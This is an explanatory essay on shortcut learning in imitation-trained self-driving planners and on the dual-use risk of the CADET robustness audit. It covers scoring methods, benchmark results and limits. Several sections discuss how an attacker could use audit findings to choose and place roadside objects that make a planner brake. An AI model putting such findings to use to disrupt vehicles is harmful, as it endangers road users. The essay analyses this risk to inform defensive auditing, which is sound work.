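# The dual-use risk of auditing planners for shortcuts

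## What is a planner's shortcut, and what is an audit for?

A planner is the part of an AI system that chooses a course of action. In a self-driving car, it chooses the car's path over the next few seconds. Researchers now mostly train planners on recordings of human driving instead of writing their rules by hand. Such planners can pick up shortcuts, which are cues that accompanied the right manoeuvre in the recordings but did not cause it. A robustness audit tests a finished model to measure which weaknesses it has and where they lie. Developers can use an audit to find and repair a planner's shortcuts, but someone who wants the car to fail could use the same findings to decide what to put in front of it. The audit is therefore dual-use, meaning that it can serve both protection and harm. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind for driving planners and names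 this risk.

CADET examines end-to-end planners, which map raw sensor input, mostly camera images, to a planned path. UniAD, a widely studied system from 2023, has learned modules that track other road users, map the road and forecast how traffic will move. A learned planner uses their outputs to produce six waypoints, half a second apart. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested how often this planner is at fault. Look kept UniAD's perception fixed, replaced its planner with ones built from textbook methods, and ran both versions in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders photorealistic scenes from real drives. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception. A planner can therefore crash even when the earlier modules provide enough information to avoid it, which is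 a reason to examine the planner separately. The comparison does not show why the learned planner failed in those 31 runs, and a shortcut is only one possible cause.

### How imitation produces shortcuts

The basic method of imitation training is behavioural cloning. Developers collect pairs of an observation X and the action A that the driver took, and fit a function π so that π(X) is as close as possible to A. Some parts of X caused the driver's action, such as a pedestrian on the crossing, while others merely accompanied it. The training procedure cannot distinguish between the two, so it favours whatever predicts A.

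The standard illustration comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's images show the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other's have the dashboard masked out. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well. On the road, the network with the dashboard in view brakes only when the light is on, because it has learned to treat an effect of braking as the cause. The other network drives well because it has learned to brake for pedestrians, the best cue left in its images.

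The mistake stays hidden during training because the light and the braking do coincide in the recordings. What the driver saw and did a moment ago influences nearly everything visible now, including the dashboard light, and is also correlated with what the driver does next. Once the network is driving, its own actions replace the driver's, and the light and the braking no longer coincide in the same way. De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification; most later work calls it causal confusion.

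De Haan and colleagues also measured this effect in five simulated control tasks, three of them Atari games, by adding the expert's previous action to what the imitator could see. In Pong, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as imitators without it, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted held-out expert actions better. De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in earlier work on simulated driving by Wang and colleagues. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance and collided nearly twice as often, though the collision counts varied widely.

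Whether more recordings fix this depends on whether they include enough cases in which the cue and the action don't occur together. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained planners on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving. A car standing still in the recordings, for example at a red light, was nearly always still standing a moment later. The planners therefore learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some of them stopped and never set off again. The share of test drives that failed in this way rose with the amount of training data, and in most scenarios the planners trained on 10 hours performed best. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to routine scenes accumulating faster than varied ones. Also training the planners to predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but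 did not remove it. All the recordings came from a single simulated town, so the experiment is better evidence about repetitive data than about training data in general.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a 2025 technical report on driving models of increasing size, reports that failures in simulated driving fall as a power law as pretraining computation grows. Scale evidently makes planners better overall, but the remaining failures may still involve shortcuts. If a cue accompanies the right action in every recording, adding similar recordings will not separate the two.

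Researchers have also disputed the diagnosis. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a paper on robot arms, note that one earlier work rejected causal confusion altogether and attributed the problem to covariate shift, in which small errors carry the imitator into situations that the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger ones. In their view, the problem, under either name, "remains a standing hazard of imitation learning". The name matters little for an audit, because an auditor can measure how strongly a plan depends on a cue without determining how the dependence arose.

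Researchers have found or suspected quite different shortcuts in driving planners. *Look* lists planners that copy the expert's previous action, or rely on the car's own motion or the navigation system's target point. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a planner could come to link intersections with slowing down, because other cars in the recordings mostly brake there. It might then slow at an empty intersection, or react late to a car that brakes somewhere else. *CADET* (Guo and colleagues) gives the example of a planner that slows near a particular building facade or roadside object. Some of these shortcuts would be easier to misuse than others, since almost anyone can leave an object at the side of a road but a passer-by cannot easily change the car's own speed reading.

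### Why ordinary scores miss them

The usual test of an end-to-end planner is open loop. The tester replays a recorded drive, asks for a plan at each moment, and measures the distance between the planned waypoints and where the human driver went. The average distance, in metres, is the L2 error. The car never carries out the plan, so the score doesn't reflect what would have happened next. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the plan and the scene changes in response.

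Open-loop error depends very little on the planner's camera input. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network with no camera input. It received only the car's recent path, speed and acceleration and a command to turn or go straight. On nuScenes, the most common dataset for such tests, its average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a full end-to-end planner. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world.

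In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues removed the recent path from the inputs because it might reveal too much, and got nearly the same result. They then tampered with the inputs of VAD itself.

| Planner and input | Average L2 error (m) | Average collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VAD, normal input | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| VAD, blank camera images | 0.46 | 0.54 |
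| VAD, speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 |
| VAD, speed reading set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Rule: keep going straight at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing, and its error grew by nine centimetres. A false speed reading ruined the plan even though the cameras worked. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports a similar test on VAD, where setting the speed to zero raised the error by more than 800%. The data explains much of this, because Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of nuScenes as driving straight ahead, where a car that keeps its speed and heading will end up close to the recorded path. They also found that the small network did worse than UniAD and VAD on a different measure, how often the plans ran into the edge of the road.

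A planner can thus have a low open-loop error while relying heavily on a shortcut, and the shortcut may even lower the error. The test recordings come from the same kind of driving as the training recordings, so a cue that accompanied braking in one set will usually accompany it in the other. Removing a shortcut also hardly changes the error. When Guo and colleagues stopped a planner from reacting to the objects that CADET had flagged, the average error changed by less than 0.1 m.

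Newer benchmarks score safety and progress in simulation, which closes part of the gap. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, so the planner could not see current traffic. On NAVSIM, where the planner commits to a single four-second path, it still scored 91.1, against 93.7 for the original planner with cameras. Its score dropped much more on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), when a language model is added to a planner, standard driving metrics cannot distinguish better causal reasoning from new shortcuts that come in through the language.

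Even a demanding closed-loop score is one number for the whole drive. It can show that a planner brakes too often, but not that a mailbox made it brake.

### Audits, attacks and access

A robustness audit supplies that missing detail. In the simplest version, the auditor deletes the mailbox from the planner's record of the scene, runs the planner again, and checks whether the path changes. If it does, and the mailbox stood well clear of the road, the auditor has found a candidate shortcut. CADET automates a similar procedure for planners that are already trained. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) introduced the Causal Probe, which tests driving models that combine vision and language for shortcuts and also requires no retraining.

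An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen to cause a model to fail. It could be a roadside board with a pattern computed to disturb a planner, or an ordinary mailbox placed by someone who knows that the planner brakes for mailboxes.

How someone finds such an input depends on their access. White-box access means access to a model's internals. It lets an engineer delete the planner's internal record of one object (its query, in the vocabulary of these systems) and recompute the path, and CADET needs this kind of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. A person who puts objects on a verge and watches which ones make passing cars slow down has black-box access. A company's engineers have white-box access to their own planner, while outsiders normally do not. The exception is research planners with public weights, such as SparseDrive, which Guo and colleagues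 audited, because outsiders can inspect their internals too.

A list of the objects that make a certain planner brake for no reason is dual-use. The planner's developer can use it to find what to fix, and someone who wants to stop the car can use it to choose an object.

A shortcut that rarely causes accidents by chance can still be dangerous if someone exploits it. Suppose a planner brakes hard whenever a mailbox stands near the lane. If p is the chance of meeting such a mailbox on a given kilometre, and q is the chance that braking there leads to a collision, then the accident rate from this cause is roughly p × q per kilometre. With few mailboxes near the lane and little traffic behind the car, that rate may be too low to show up in any fleet's statistics. This is a natural failure, and its frequency depends on where mailboxes and traffic happen to be. An adversary who knows about the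 shortcut can place a mailbox at a chosen spot, which makes p equal to one there, and can pick a fast road with a lorry close behind the car so that q is high as well. The attack does require the shortcut to work dependably at the chosen place and time.

The repair, however, is the same for natural failures and attacks. A planner that no longer depends on mailboxes is safe whether a mailbox is there by chance or was planted by an attacker. Natural failures are also reason enough to audit a planner that nobody has ever planned to attack, so the case for auditing does not depend on how likely attacks are.

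### The risk as CADET's authors put it

Guo and colleagues discuss the dual-use risk near the end of *CADET*, in a three-sentence paragraph headed "Broader Impact". They say that auditing a deployed planner supports safer deployment and more honest reporting of robustness, but concede that someone could, in principle, use the same method to find "exploitable shortcuts" in a planner. In response, they frame CADET "as a defensive diagnostic" and release it with the benchmark, so that weaknesses are "measured and repaired rather than hidden". The paragraph contains no estimate of how likely misuse is and no evidence that either step reduces it.

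The sentence joins two measures, and a tool can have either without the other. Defensive framing states the tool's purpose. It can influence how readers understand the tool and what they consider a proper use of it, but the code computes the same list of shortcuts for every user. The joint release of the tool and a benchmark reduces the risk if developers run the benchmark on their own planners, find the shortcuts and remove them before anyone exploits them. It does very little otherwise.

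## How does an audit locate a shortcut?

To find a shortcut, an auditor has to compare how strongly the plan depends on an object with how strongly it should. A planner that brakes for a pedestrian on a crossing depends on the pedestrian, as it should. If it brakes just as hard for a mailbox beside the road, it depends on the mailbox just as strongly, but without justification. CADET measures the dependence by deleting objects one at a time, and it uses simple physics to estimate whether each object could matter.

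### Measuring what the plan depends on

Guo and colleagues treat the planner as a function f(Q, e), where Q is the set of queries, one for each perceived object, and e is the state of the car itself. The output is the plan, a list of six waypoints. For each query i, CADET compares the plan made with all the queries to the plan made without query i:

rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f₋ᵢ(Q, e)‖

This distance is the object's influence. CADET then divides it by the largest influence in the scene, so the object that moves the plan most gets a 1 and every other object a value between 0 and 1.

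SparseDrive, the planner that Guo and colleagues audited, suits this procedure well. It stores each perceived road user as a feature (a list of numbers computed from the camera images) and a box that gives position, size, heading and velocity (Sun, Lin and colleagues, *SparseDrive*, 2024). The planning stage reads the 50 detections with the highest confidence. CADET sets the feature of one detection to zero and reruns only the planning stage, because the camera processing and the map stay the same. The audit took minutes on one 16 GB graphics card.

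SparseDrive proposes six candidate paths for the current driving command, sets the score of any candidate that would hit another road user to zero, and outputs the one with the highest remaining score. Removing an object can therefore shift the chosen path slightly or cause SparseDrive to choose a quite different one.

Reading the planner's attention weights, which control how much information from each object flows into the plan, would take less computation than removing objects to estimate their influence. Some planners output these weights on every run with no extra computation, but SparseDrive's attention code does not. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) compared attention weights with object removal in more than 80,000 simulated scenes, using PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects instead of camera images. None of the usual ways of combining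 the weights identified all the objects whose removal changed the plan, and the settings that identified most of them also picked out many objects with little or no effect. The weights identified influential objects fairly well on straight single-lane roads, but less well on multi-lane roads and at junctions.

A neural network needs a value in every input slot. As *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out, anyone who removes an input therefore has to choose a convention for what replaces it. CADET uses zeros. A zeroed record is unlikely to have appeared in the planner's training data, so part of the change in the plan may be caused by the odd record rather than the missing object. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that, for image models, the replacements that remove information most effectively also push the input furthest from the model's training data.

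The other option is to paint the object out of the camera image. *What Do They See?* (2026) does this with a generative image model, so that the result still looks like an ordinary street. Painting can go wrong, so *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which compares six driving models on the same edited frames, checks every edit with an object detector. Zeroing a query avoids this problem and is exactly repeatable.

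Deleting an object's query does not hide the object completely, however. SparseDrive builds its representation of the car itself partly from the front-camera image. One reason, according to Sun and colleagues, is that the image can make up for obstacles the detector misses. A van is still visible in that image after CADET deletes its query, so CADET measures only the influence that passes through the query.

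### Estimating what should matter

Influence alone cannot tell a pedestrian from a mailbox. CADET's second ingredient is the physics prior, a number from 0 to 1 for whether the object could physically affect the car's decision:

prior = confidence × max(corridor overlap, collision urgency) × class weight

The corridor is the strip of road the car is about to use, and in the SparseDrive audit it extends 2 m to either side. Collision urgency rises as the time to a possible collision shrinks. The larger of the two is used, so an object can score high on either one. A car cutting in from the next lane may be seconds from a collision before it enters the corridor. A car parked well off the road scores near zero on both. The class weight depends on the kind of object, and the confidence is the detector's estimate of how likely the object is to be real.

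Such a formula is useful because it does not come from the training data. If mailboxes and braking happened to coincide in the recordings, any statistic computed from those recordings would contain the same coincidence, but the distance between a mailbox and the lane does not depend on it.

The obvious alternative to a formula is human judgement. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to watch each of a set of 20-second recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars and mark every road user that influenced the car. They counted a road user as causal if anyone marked it. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene qualified, and 24% of those were marked by only one person. A formula avoids such disagreements and takes almost no work per scene, but it accounts only for the factors its designers thought of.

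CADET's formula doesn't account for objects that are informative without being hazards. Roelofs and colleagues deleted the non-causal road users and examined how models' forecasts of the car's path changed. Some of the new forecasts broke the rules of the road layout, which suggests that the models had used other vehicles to work out where a car can drive. A row of parked cars, for example, shows where the road runs, but CADET would give those cars a prior near zero and could count the planner's reliance on them as a shortcut. Whether that reliance is a fault depends on what other information the planner has; the models that Roelofs and colleagues tested had a detailed map.

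### Combining the two into a score

CADET multiplies the parts together:

score = influence × (1 − prior) × (1 + λ × instability)

Instability is how much an object's influence varies between environments such as sun, rain and night, and λ sets how much weight this gets. An object with a prior of 0.6 or more is exempt, however large its influence. The audit flags any other object whose score exceeds 0.5.

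The table shows the formula's results for the average values in SpurGen, with instability set to zero. Guo and colleagues built SpurGen, a set of artificial scenes, to test CADET.

| Object | Influence | Prior | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
| Vehicle in the path or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | Protected by its prior |
| Pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.14 | Protected by its prior |
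| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Not flagged at this average |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Ignored |

The mailbox and the vehicle influence the planner about equally, and only the prior separates them. The tree has as low a prior as the mailbox, but the planner does not react to it. The billboard's average influence is misleading because the planner in these scenes reacts to billboards only in sunshine, which is a third of the cases. If all the influence falls in those cases, it averages about 0.75 there, and CADET does flag the billboard.

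Dividing by the largest influence in the scene makes each score relative to the other objects there, so it doesn't show how far an object moves the car. On a quiet road where nothing affects the plan much, a roadside object may still have an influence of 1 and be flagged if its prior is low. In a scene where a pedestrian changes the plan drastically, a roadside object with 40% of that effect is not flagged. Anyone looking for the most dangerous shortcut, whether to repair or exploit it, also needs the undivided figures.

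### Testing the score on planted shortcuts

Recordings of real traffic do not come with labels for which dependencies are shortcuts, so SpurGen plants shortcuts in a simple stand-in planner. Its 400 generated scenes are divided almost equally between sun, rain and night, and contain 1,781 objects: vehicles in the path or cutting in, pedestrians, trees, billboards and mailboxes. The planner brakes for the real hazards. Guo and colleagues also made it brake for mailboxes in every environment and for billboards in sunny scenes, which gives 255 known cases of shortcut reliance. To make the shortcuts harder to locate, they gave the planner some sensible behaviors that depend on the environment, such as extra caution around pedestrians at night, and placed a few mailboxes near the edge of the lane.

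The table compares CADET with three simpler rules. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are shortcuts, recall is the share of shortcuts that the rule flags, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last column gives F1 with strong random errors added to the objects' positions, velocities and confidences.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with noise |
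|---|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Low physics prior | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Influence differs between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Flagging by influence catches nearly all the shortcuts, but two out of three flags are false alarms, because it also flags things a planner should react strongly to, such as a car in its path. Flagging by the prior picks out every tree by the road, including those the planner ignores.

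The third rule rests on the statistical idea that a real cause should have the same effect everywhere, while a coincidence holds only in some settings. It tests whether the influence of a class of objects differs significantly between sun, rain and night, and flags the influential members of any class for which it does. The rule catches the billboard, but it also flags pedestrians and vehicles cutting in, because a careful driver treats them differently at night or in the rain. It misses the mailbox, which makes the planner brake in all weathers. Comparing environments cannot reveal a shortcut that works equally well in all of them, which is the main reason for using outside knowledge such as physics.

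SpurGen is an easy test for the score, though, because Guo and colleagues placed nearly all the shortcut objects away from the lane and the hazards in or near it, which is close to what the physics prior measures. The result shows that the score works when its central assumption holds, but it is little evidence of how often the assumption holds on real roads. The score's accuracy also depended on the version of the stand-in planner. F1 was 0.96 for a version that relies heavily on the shortcuts, 0.61 for one that relies on them weakly, and 0.75 for one that reacts mostly to real hazards. CADET still beat every simpler rule on every version.

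None of these figures include the instability term, because it requires several measurements of the same object in different environments and an audit of single frames doesn't provide them. Guo and colleagues tested the term separately on 2,000 artificial objects. Using only influence and the prior, the score detected 19% of the shortcuts that looked physically plausible but varied between environments. Adding instability raised this to 77%. Since they had generated those objects with high instability, the test confirms that the formula responds to instability, but not that real shortcuts are unstable.

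### What the audit found in SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues then ran CADET on the public version of SparseDrive, using 81 frames (about forty seconds of driving) from the small validation set of nuScenes. The frames gave 4,016 queries, about 50 per frame. Influence here is the relative change in the plan, without the division by the largest value in the scene.

| Group of objects | Average influence |
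|---|---|
| Relevant (prior of at least 0.6) | 0.046 |
| Irrelevant (prior below 0.2) | 0.005 |
| Most influential irrelevant object in each frame | 0.048 |

On average, a relevant road user moves SparseDrive's plan more than nine times as much as an irrelevant one, so the planner mostly relies on the right things. In a typical frame, however, one irrelevant object moves the plan about as much as a relevant one does. An average over all objects would hide this problem, which Guo and colleagues conclude is concentrated in a few objects and occasionally severe.

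The figure of 0.048 should be read with caution because it is an average of maxima, and the largest of some forty values will exceed their mean even if the differences between them are noise. The effect is also modest. If the relative change is the size of the difference divided by the size of the original plan, then for a car going straight ahead at 50 km/h, a plan to drive 2.4 km/h slower would give 0.048. That average is far from hard braking, though individual frames may show much larger effects.

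Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that PlanT 2.0 changes its plan somewhat when the same objects arrive in a different order, which should make no difference. They used these changes to set a noise floor and counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s (7.2 km/h) or the path by more than 1.5 m on average. SparseDrive is a different planner, and its noise floor may be far lower. But CADET's procedure doesn't measure a noise floor, so some of its flags could be for objects whose effect is no larger than the noise.

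The group of relevant objects is also small. In a further breakdown of the same frames, Guo and colleagues count 64 relevant objects, fewer than one per frame, along with 3,151 irrelevant ones and 150 that CADET flagged. The flagged objects had an average influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the relevant ones.

### Masking the flagged objects

After CADET flags queries, it can remove them all and run the planner again, a step Guo and colleagues call test-time causal masking. The shortcut remains in the planner's parameters, but the object that would trigger it no longer reaches the planning stage. Producing the masked plan takes one extra run, but finding the flags in a new frame takes one run for each object, which matters if a car does this while driving.

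| SparseDrive, 81 frames | Objects masked per frame | Average L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| High-influence objects masked | 2.26 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| CADET's flagged objects masked | 1.63 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

Masking the flagged objects raises the open-loop error by only 7 cm, or about 8%, which Guo and colleagues describe as unchanged. The collision rate of 0.08% is weak evidence in either direction, because in 81 frames of six waypoints each it can represent at most one or two waypoints. The planner's dependence on relevant road users stayed at 0.041, so the planner did not start to ignore them when the flagged objects disappeared. These figures rule out a large disruption, but they do not show that the car would drive more safely, because open-loop error reflects little of what a planner relies on.

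The real hazards in SpurGen are known, so the side effects of masking can be examined more closely there. CADET masked 13% of the objects and left the planner's response to hazards unchanged at 0.69, on an index that Guo and colleagues define. Masking all high-influence objects removed 38% of the total and cut that response to 0.17, which means the planner largely stopped responding to hazards in traffic.

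Masking everything with a low prior removed 67% of the objects, and the response to hazards again stayed at 0.69. This crude mask did better than CADET on the paper's stability score, though that score has problems. A developer who only wants the planner to ignore roadside objects may therefore not need to know which of them it relies on. That knowledge is useful for other purposes, such as deciding what to change in the training data, but it is also the part of the audit that could interest an attacker. It is unknown whether a real planner would still work after losing two thirds of its input.

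### Shortcuts that the score misses

Removing objects one at a time fails when two objects have the same effect. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two vehicles approach. Removing either vehicle still leaves the car waiting for the other, so neither appears to have any influence. For the same reason, CADET would miss two mailboxes that each make a planner brake. The paper's method instead starts from an empty road and adds one object at a time, which shows that each vehicle is enough to stop the car. This would also expose each mailbox, although a learned planner may behave oddly on a road emptier than any in its training data.

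A planner can also spread its reliance over many objects. Roelofs and colleagues found signs of this in the forecasting models. When they deleted all the non-causal road users from a scene, the forecast error changed by 25 to 38% on average, depending on the model. When they deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones, the average change dropped from 0.131 m to 0.051 m. Parked cars may matter as a group even if no single one matters much. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest a less worrying explanation, that nearly empty scenes are rare in the training data and the models handle them badly. In either case, scoring objects individually will miss the effect, and Guo and colleagues plan to add a criterion for sets of objects.

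The audit misses weak shortcuts because, even with a prior of zero, an object is flagged only if it has more than half the influence of the strongest object in the scene. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised F1 on SpurGen slightly, to 0.94, but would produce more false alarms in real traffic.

Some objects have no query because the standard nuScenes detection task covers only ten classes, including cars, pedestrians, traffic cones and barriers, but not mailboxes, billboards or building facades. CADET therefore could not have found SpurGen's mailbox example in SparseDrive, although the planner could still react to a mailbox through the front-camera image. The audit of SparseDrive instead found irrelevant road users and other detected objects.

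An audit that works directly on the images does not have this gap. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, divide the six camera images into small patches. They search for the patches that reproduce the planned path when everything else is blanked out, and that change it most when blanked out themselves. They use the resulting maps to compute how concentrated the planner's reliance is. On BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three other end-to-end planners, these measures separated plans that would hit an obstacle from plans that would not with an average AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search takes from about three minutes per frame for GenAD to 21 minutes for UniAD. It also identifies patches instead of named objects and has no equivalent of the physics prior, so a person still has to judge whether the planner should have relied on a given patch.

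The prior creates another blind spot. CADET exempts any object that could physically matter, but a planner can react to such an object for the wrong reason. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) edited a simulated construction site consisting of a warning sign with cones behind it. When they removed the cones, the planner no longer reacted to the sign, even though it still blocked the lane, because the planner had learned to avoid cones rather than obstacles in general. CADET would exempt the cones because they stand in the corridor, and it would not flag the sign because it only looks for objects with too much influence. *Beyond the Leaderboard* tests for too little influence by checking whether a pedestrian has any effect on the plan. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the whole site into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own. CADET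 could catch that mistake, because the prior would now be low, but only if someone supplied the edited scene.

### Real hazards that the score flags

The exemption for objects with a high prior protects only those real hazards that have a high prior, although it is meant to stop CADET from flagging any real hazard. In SpurGen, CADET occasionally flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in, because the vehicle was neither in the corridor nor close to a collision at that moment. Masking would then delete a vehicle that the planner was correctly taking into account.

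More seriously, the formula could also lead CADET to flag a pedestrian straight ahead. The detector's confidence multiplies the rest of the prior, so if no factor exceeds 1, a pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.4 has a prior of at most 0.4. If this pedestrian has the largest influence in the scene, the score is at least 0.6, which is enough for CADET to flag the pedestrian. The SparseDrive audit included detections with a confidence as low as 0.25. Such cases may be rare, since CADET's F1 on SpurGen hardly fell when Guo and colleagues added noise to the confidences, but real frames have no labels from which to count them.

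### How far the SparseDrive result carries

SparseDrive is the only real planner that Guo and colleagues audited. They expect the method to work on any planner that exposes its queries, and leave UniAD and VAD to later work. SparseDrive normally keeps a memory of recent frames, but they cleared it before each frame so that the frames would be independent. Sun and colleagues report an average error of 0.61 m on the full validation set for this version of the planner with its memory, and 0.77 m for a variant trained without it. The audited planner started from 0.89 m on its 81 frames. Some of the difference may come from the choice of frames, but a planner without its memory could well rely on different objects than one that has it.

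Clearing the memory also made it simpler to remove a road user. In normal use, if CADET deleted a road user's query from the current frame, that road user would still be present in the stored frames, and the plan might change less.

The audit was also open loop throughout, whereas on the road SparseDrive would replan several times a second. An irrelevant object may shift one plan but not the next, so that the car barely reacts, or it may shift every plan while it is in view and bring the car to a halt. Because the audit used 81 separate frames, it cannot show which would happen.

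## What would an attacker gain from the audit, and what would still be missing?

An audit and an attack can both start by measuring how far the plan moves when one object appears or disappears. A developer who wants to know how much a planner relies on irrelevant objects will average that distance over many objects. An attacker needs only one object that works, so cares about the largest value.

### The average and the maximum

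Suppose a set of recordings contains n irrelevant objects, and rᵢ is the influence of object i. The audit's average is

average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

An attacker can also use objects that are not in the recordings. Let P be the set of objects that someone could put beside a road, each with a kind and a position, and let Q + x be the planner's queries once object x is in view. The attacker's figure is then

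maximum = largest value of ‖f(Q + x, e) − f(Q, e)‖ for any x in P

Guo and colleagues report the average for SparseDrive but do not compute this maximum, which is an extension of their definition of influence.

One object can have a large influence even when the average is low. Influence cannot be negative, so the largest of n values can be up to n times their mean. The SparseDrive frames contained about 39 irrelevant objects each, with an average influence of 0.005. One object per frame could therefore have an influence of almost 0.2 without changing that average, if the others had none. For a car going straight ahead at 50 km/h, that could mean a plan to drive about 10 km/h slower. Guo and colleagues measured a peak of 0.048 per frame, well below this limit but nearly ten times the mean. In a typical frame, the most influential irrelevant object accounts for about a quarter of the total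 influence of the irrelevant objects.

Even the peak does not measure the largest effect an attacker could cause. The true maximum could be higher, because the peak is an average over 81 frames, whereas an attacker could choose the place where the effect is largest, and because the peak covers only objects that happened to be there. It could also be lower, because noise inflates the measured peaks and some of the objects behind them, such as a passing bus, would be hard to arrange.

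Influence is also a distance, so it measures how much the plan changes but not whether the change is dangerous. *Beyond the Leaderboard* compared the plans of six driving models with and without a pedestrian in the image. The pedestrian's presence changed the plan appreciably in 121 cases. It moved the planned path farther from the pedestrian in 43 of them and closer in 42.

A search over objects that are not there can serve safety too. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use one to decide which parts of a camera image deserve a closer look. For a planner π and a scene S, they compute the set of states x at which an added object would change the car's action:

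Z(S) = {x : π(S ∪ {oₓ}) ≠ π(S)}

In practice, they try a hypothetical object of fixed size at each point of a grid on the ground. The car then runs its detector at high resolution only on the parts of the image that cover Z(S) and on the detections that the current action depends on. On about 98% of frames, this gave the same action as examining the whole image at high resolution, while using about a quarter of the pixels.

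For a sound planner, Z(S) is mostly the stretch of road ahead, where an object ought to change the action. Any part of Z(S) well off the road would be a candidate shortcut. Pham Cong and colleagues did not use this kind of search to look for shortcuts, but it can find some that CADET's removals cannot, because removing objects cannot test a kind of object that never appears in the recordings. It would also show an attacker where to place objects.

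Trying objects one at a time can miss combinations. Pham Cong and colleagues prove that this method is enough for certain simple planners, such as a braking controller that responds only to the most urgent object. But if a planner adds up the effects of several objects, three of them together might make it brake when none would alone.

### CADET's insertion test

CADET includes a test that adds objects, which Guo and colleagues designed to check whether masking works. Their more obvious option was to delete the objects with a low physics prior and see whether the plan changed. But a mask that has already removed all those objects passes such a test with a perfect score of 1.00, whether or not the planner relied on any of them. The insertion test instead adds one new irrelevant object, well clear of the car's corridor, and runs the audit, the masking and the planner again:

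stability = 1 − average distance between the plans with and without the new object

On SpurGen, the artificial benchmark with planted shortcuts, a new roadside object moved the plan by an average of 0.18 on a normalised scale (stability 0.82), and masking reduced this to 0.03 (stability 0.97). CADET flagged 80% of the inserted objects. It missed almost all of the others because their influence was below the threshold, and few because the physics prior was wrong about them.

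| Version of the stand-in planner | No masking | CADET's flagged objects masked | All low-prior objects masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reliance on shortcuts | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Default | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Strong reliance on shortcuts | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Reacts mostly to real hazards | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The last column suggests that a masking rule can pass this test by deletion, although Guo and colleagues describe it as a test that no masking rule can pass that way. A mask that deletes everything off the road will also delete the new object, so it scores almost perfectly without identifying any shortcuts.

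The test resembles an attacker's search because it adds an object that a person could add, leaves the rest of the scene alone and measures the effect on the plan. The main difference is that it places the object at random and averages the results, whereas an attacker would keep the placement with the largest effect. The average of 0.03 after masking could mean that ninety out of a hundred placements have no effect and the other ten move the plan by 0.3, which is more than the average before masking. Guo and colleagues do not report the spread, so the test shows that masking helps against objects that turn up by chance, but not how much it would help against an object placed by an attacker.

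Guo and colleagues report one extreme case. In a SpurGen scene with three irrelevant objects off the road, the stand-in planner intended to travel 23.0 m. After CADET masked the objects, the planner intended to travel 35.9 m along the road, which was clear. The objects had shortened the plan by 12.9 m, or 36%. Guo and colleagues chose this scene because masking changed the plan more there than in any other scene that suited the illustration, so it is close to the kind of case an attacker would look for. The case is weak evidence about real planners, because the researchers built the shortcuts into the stand-in on purpose, and the same masking moved SparseDrive's path only slightly.

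### What the audit supplies

For each object, the audit gives its type, its position relative to the car and how strongly it affects the plan. With recordings from several environments, the audit can also indicate when the effect occurs, for example only in sunshine. Without this information, an attacker would have to try many objects in many positions. The audit could reduce these to a short list, which is probably its main value for misuse, although no source measures how much effort this would save.

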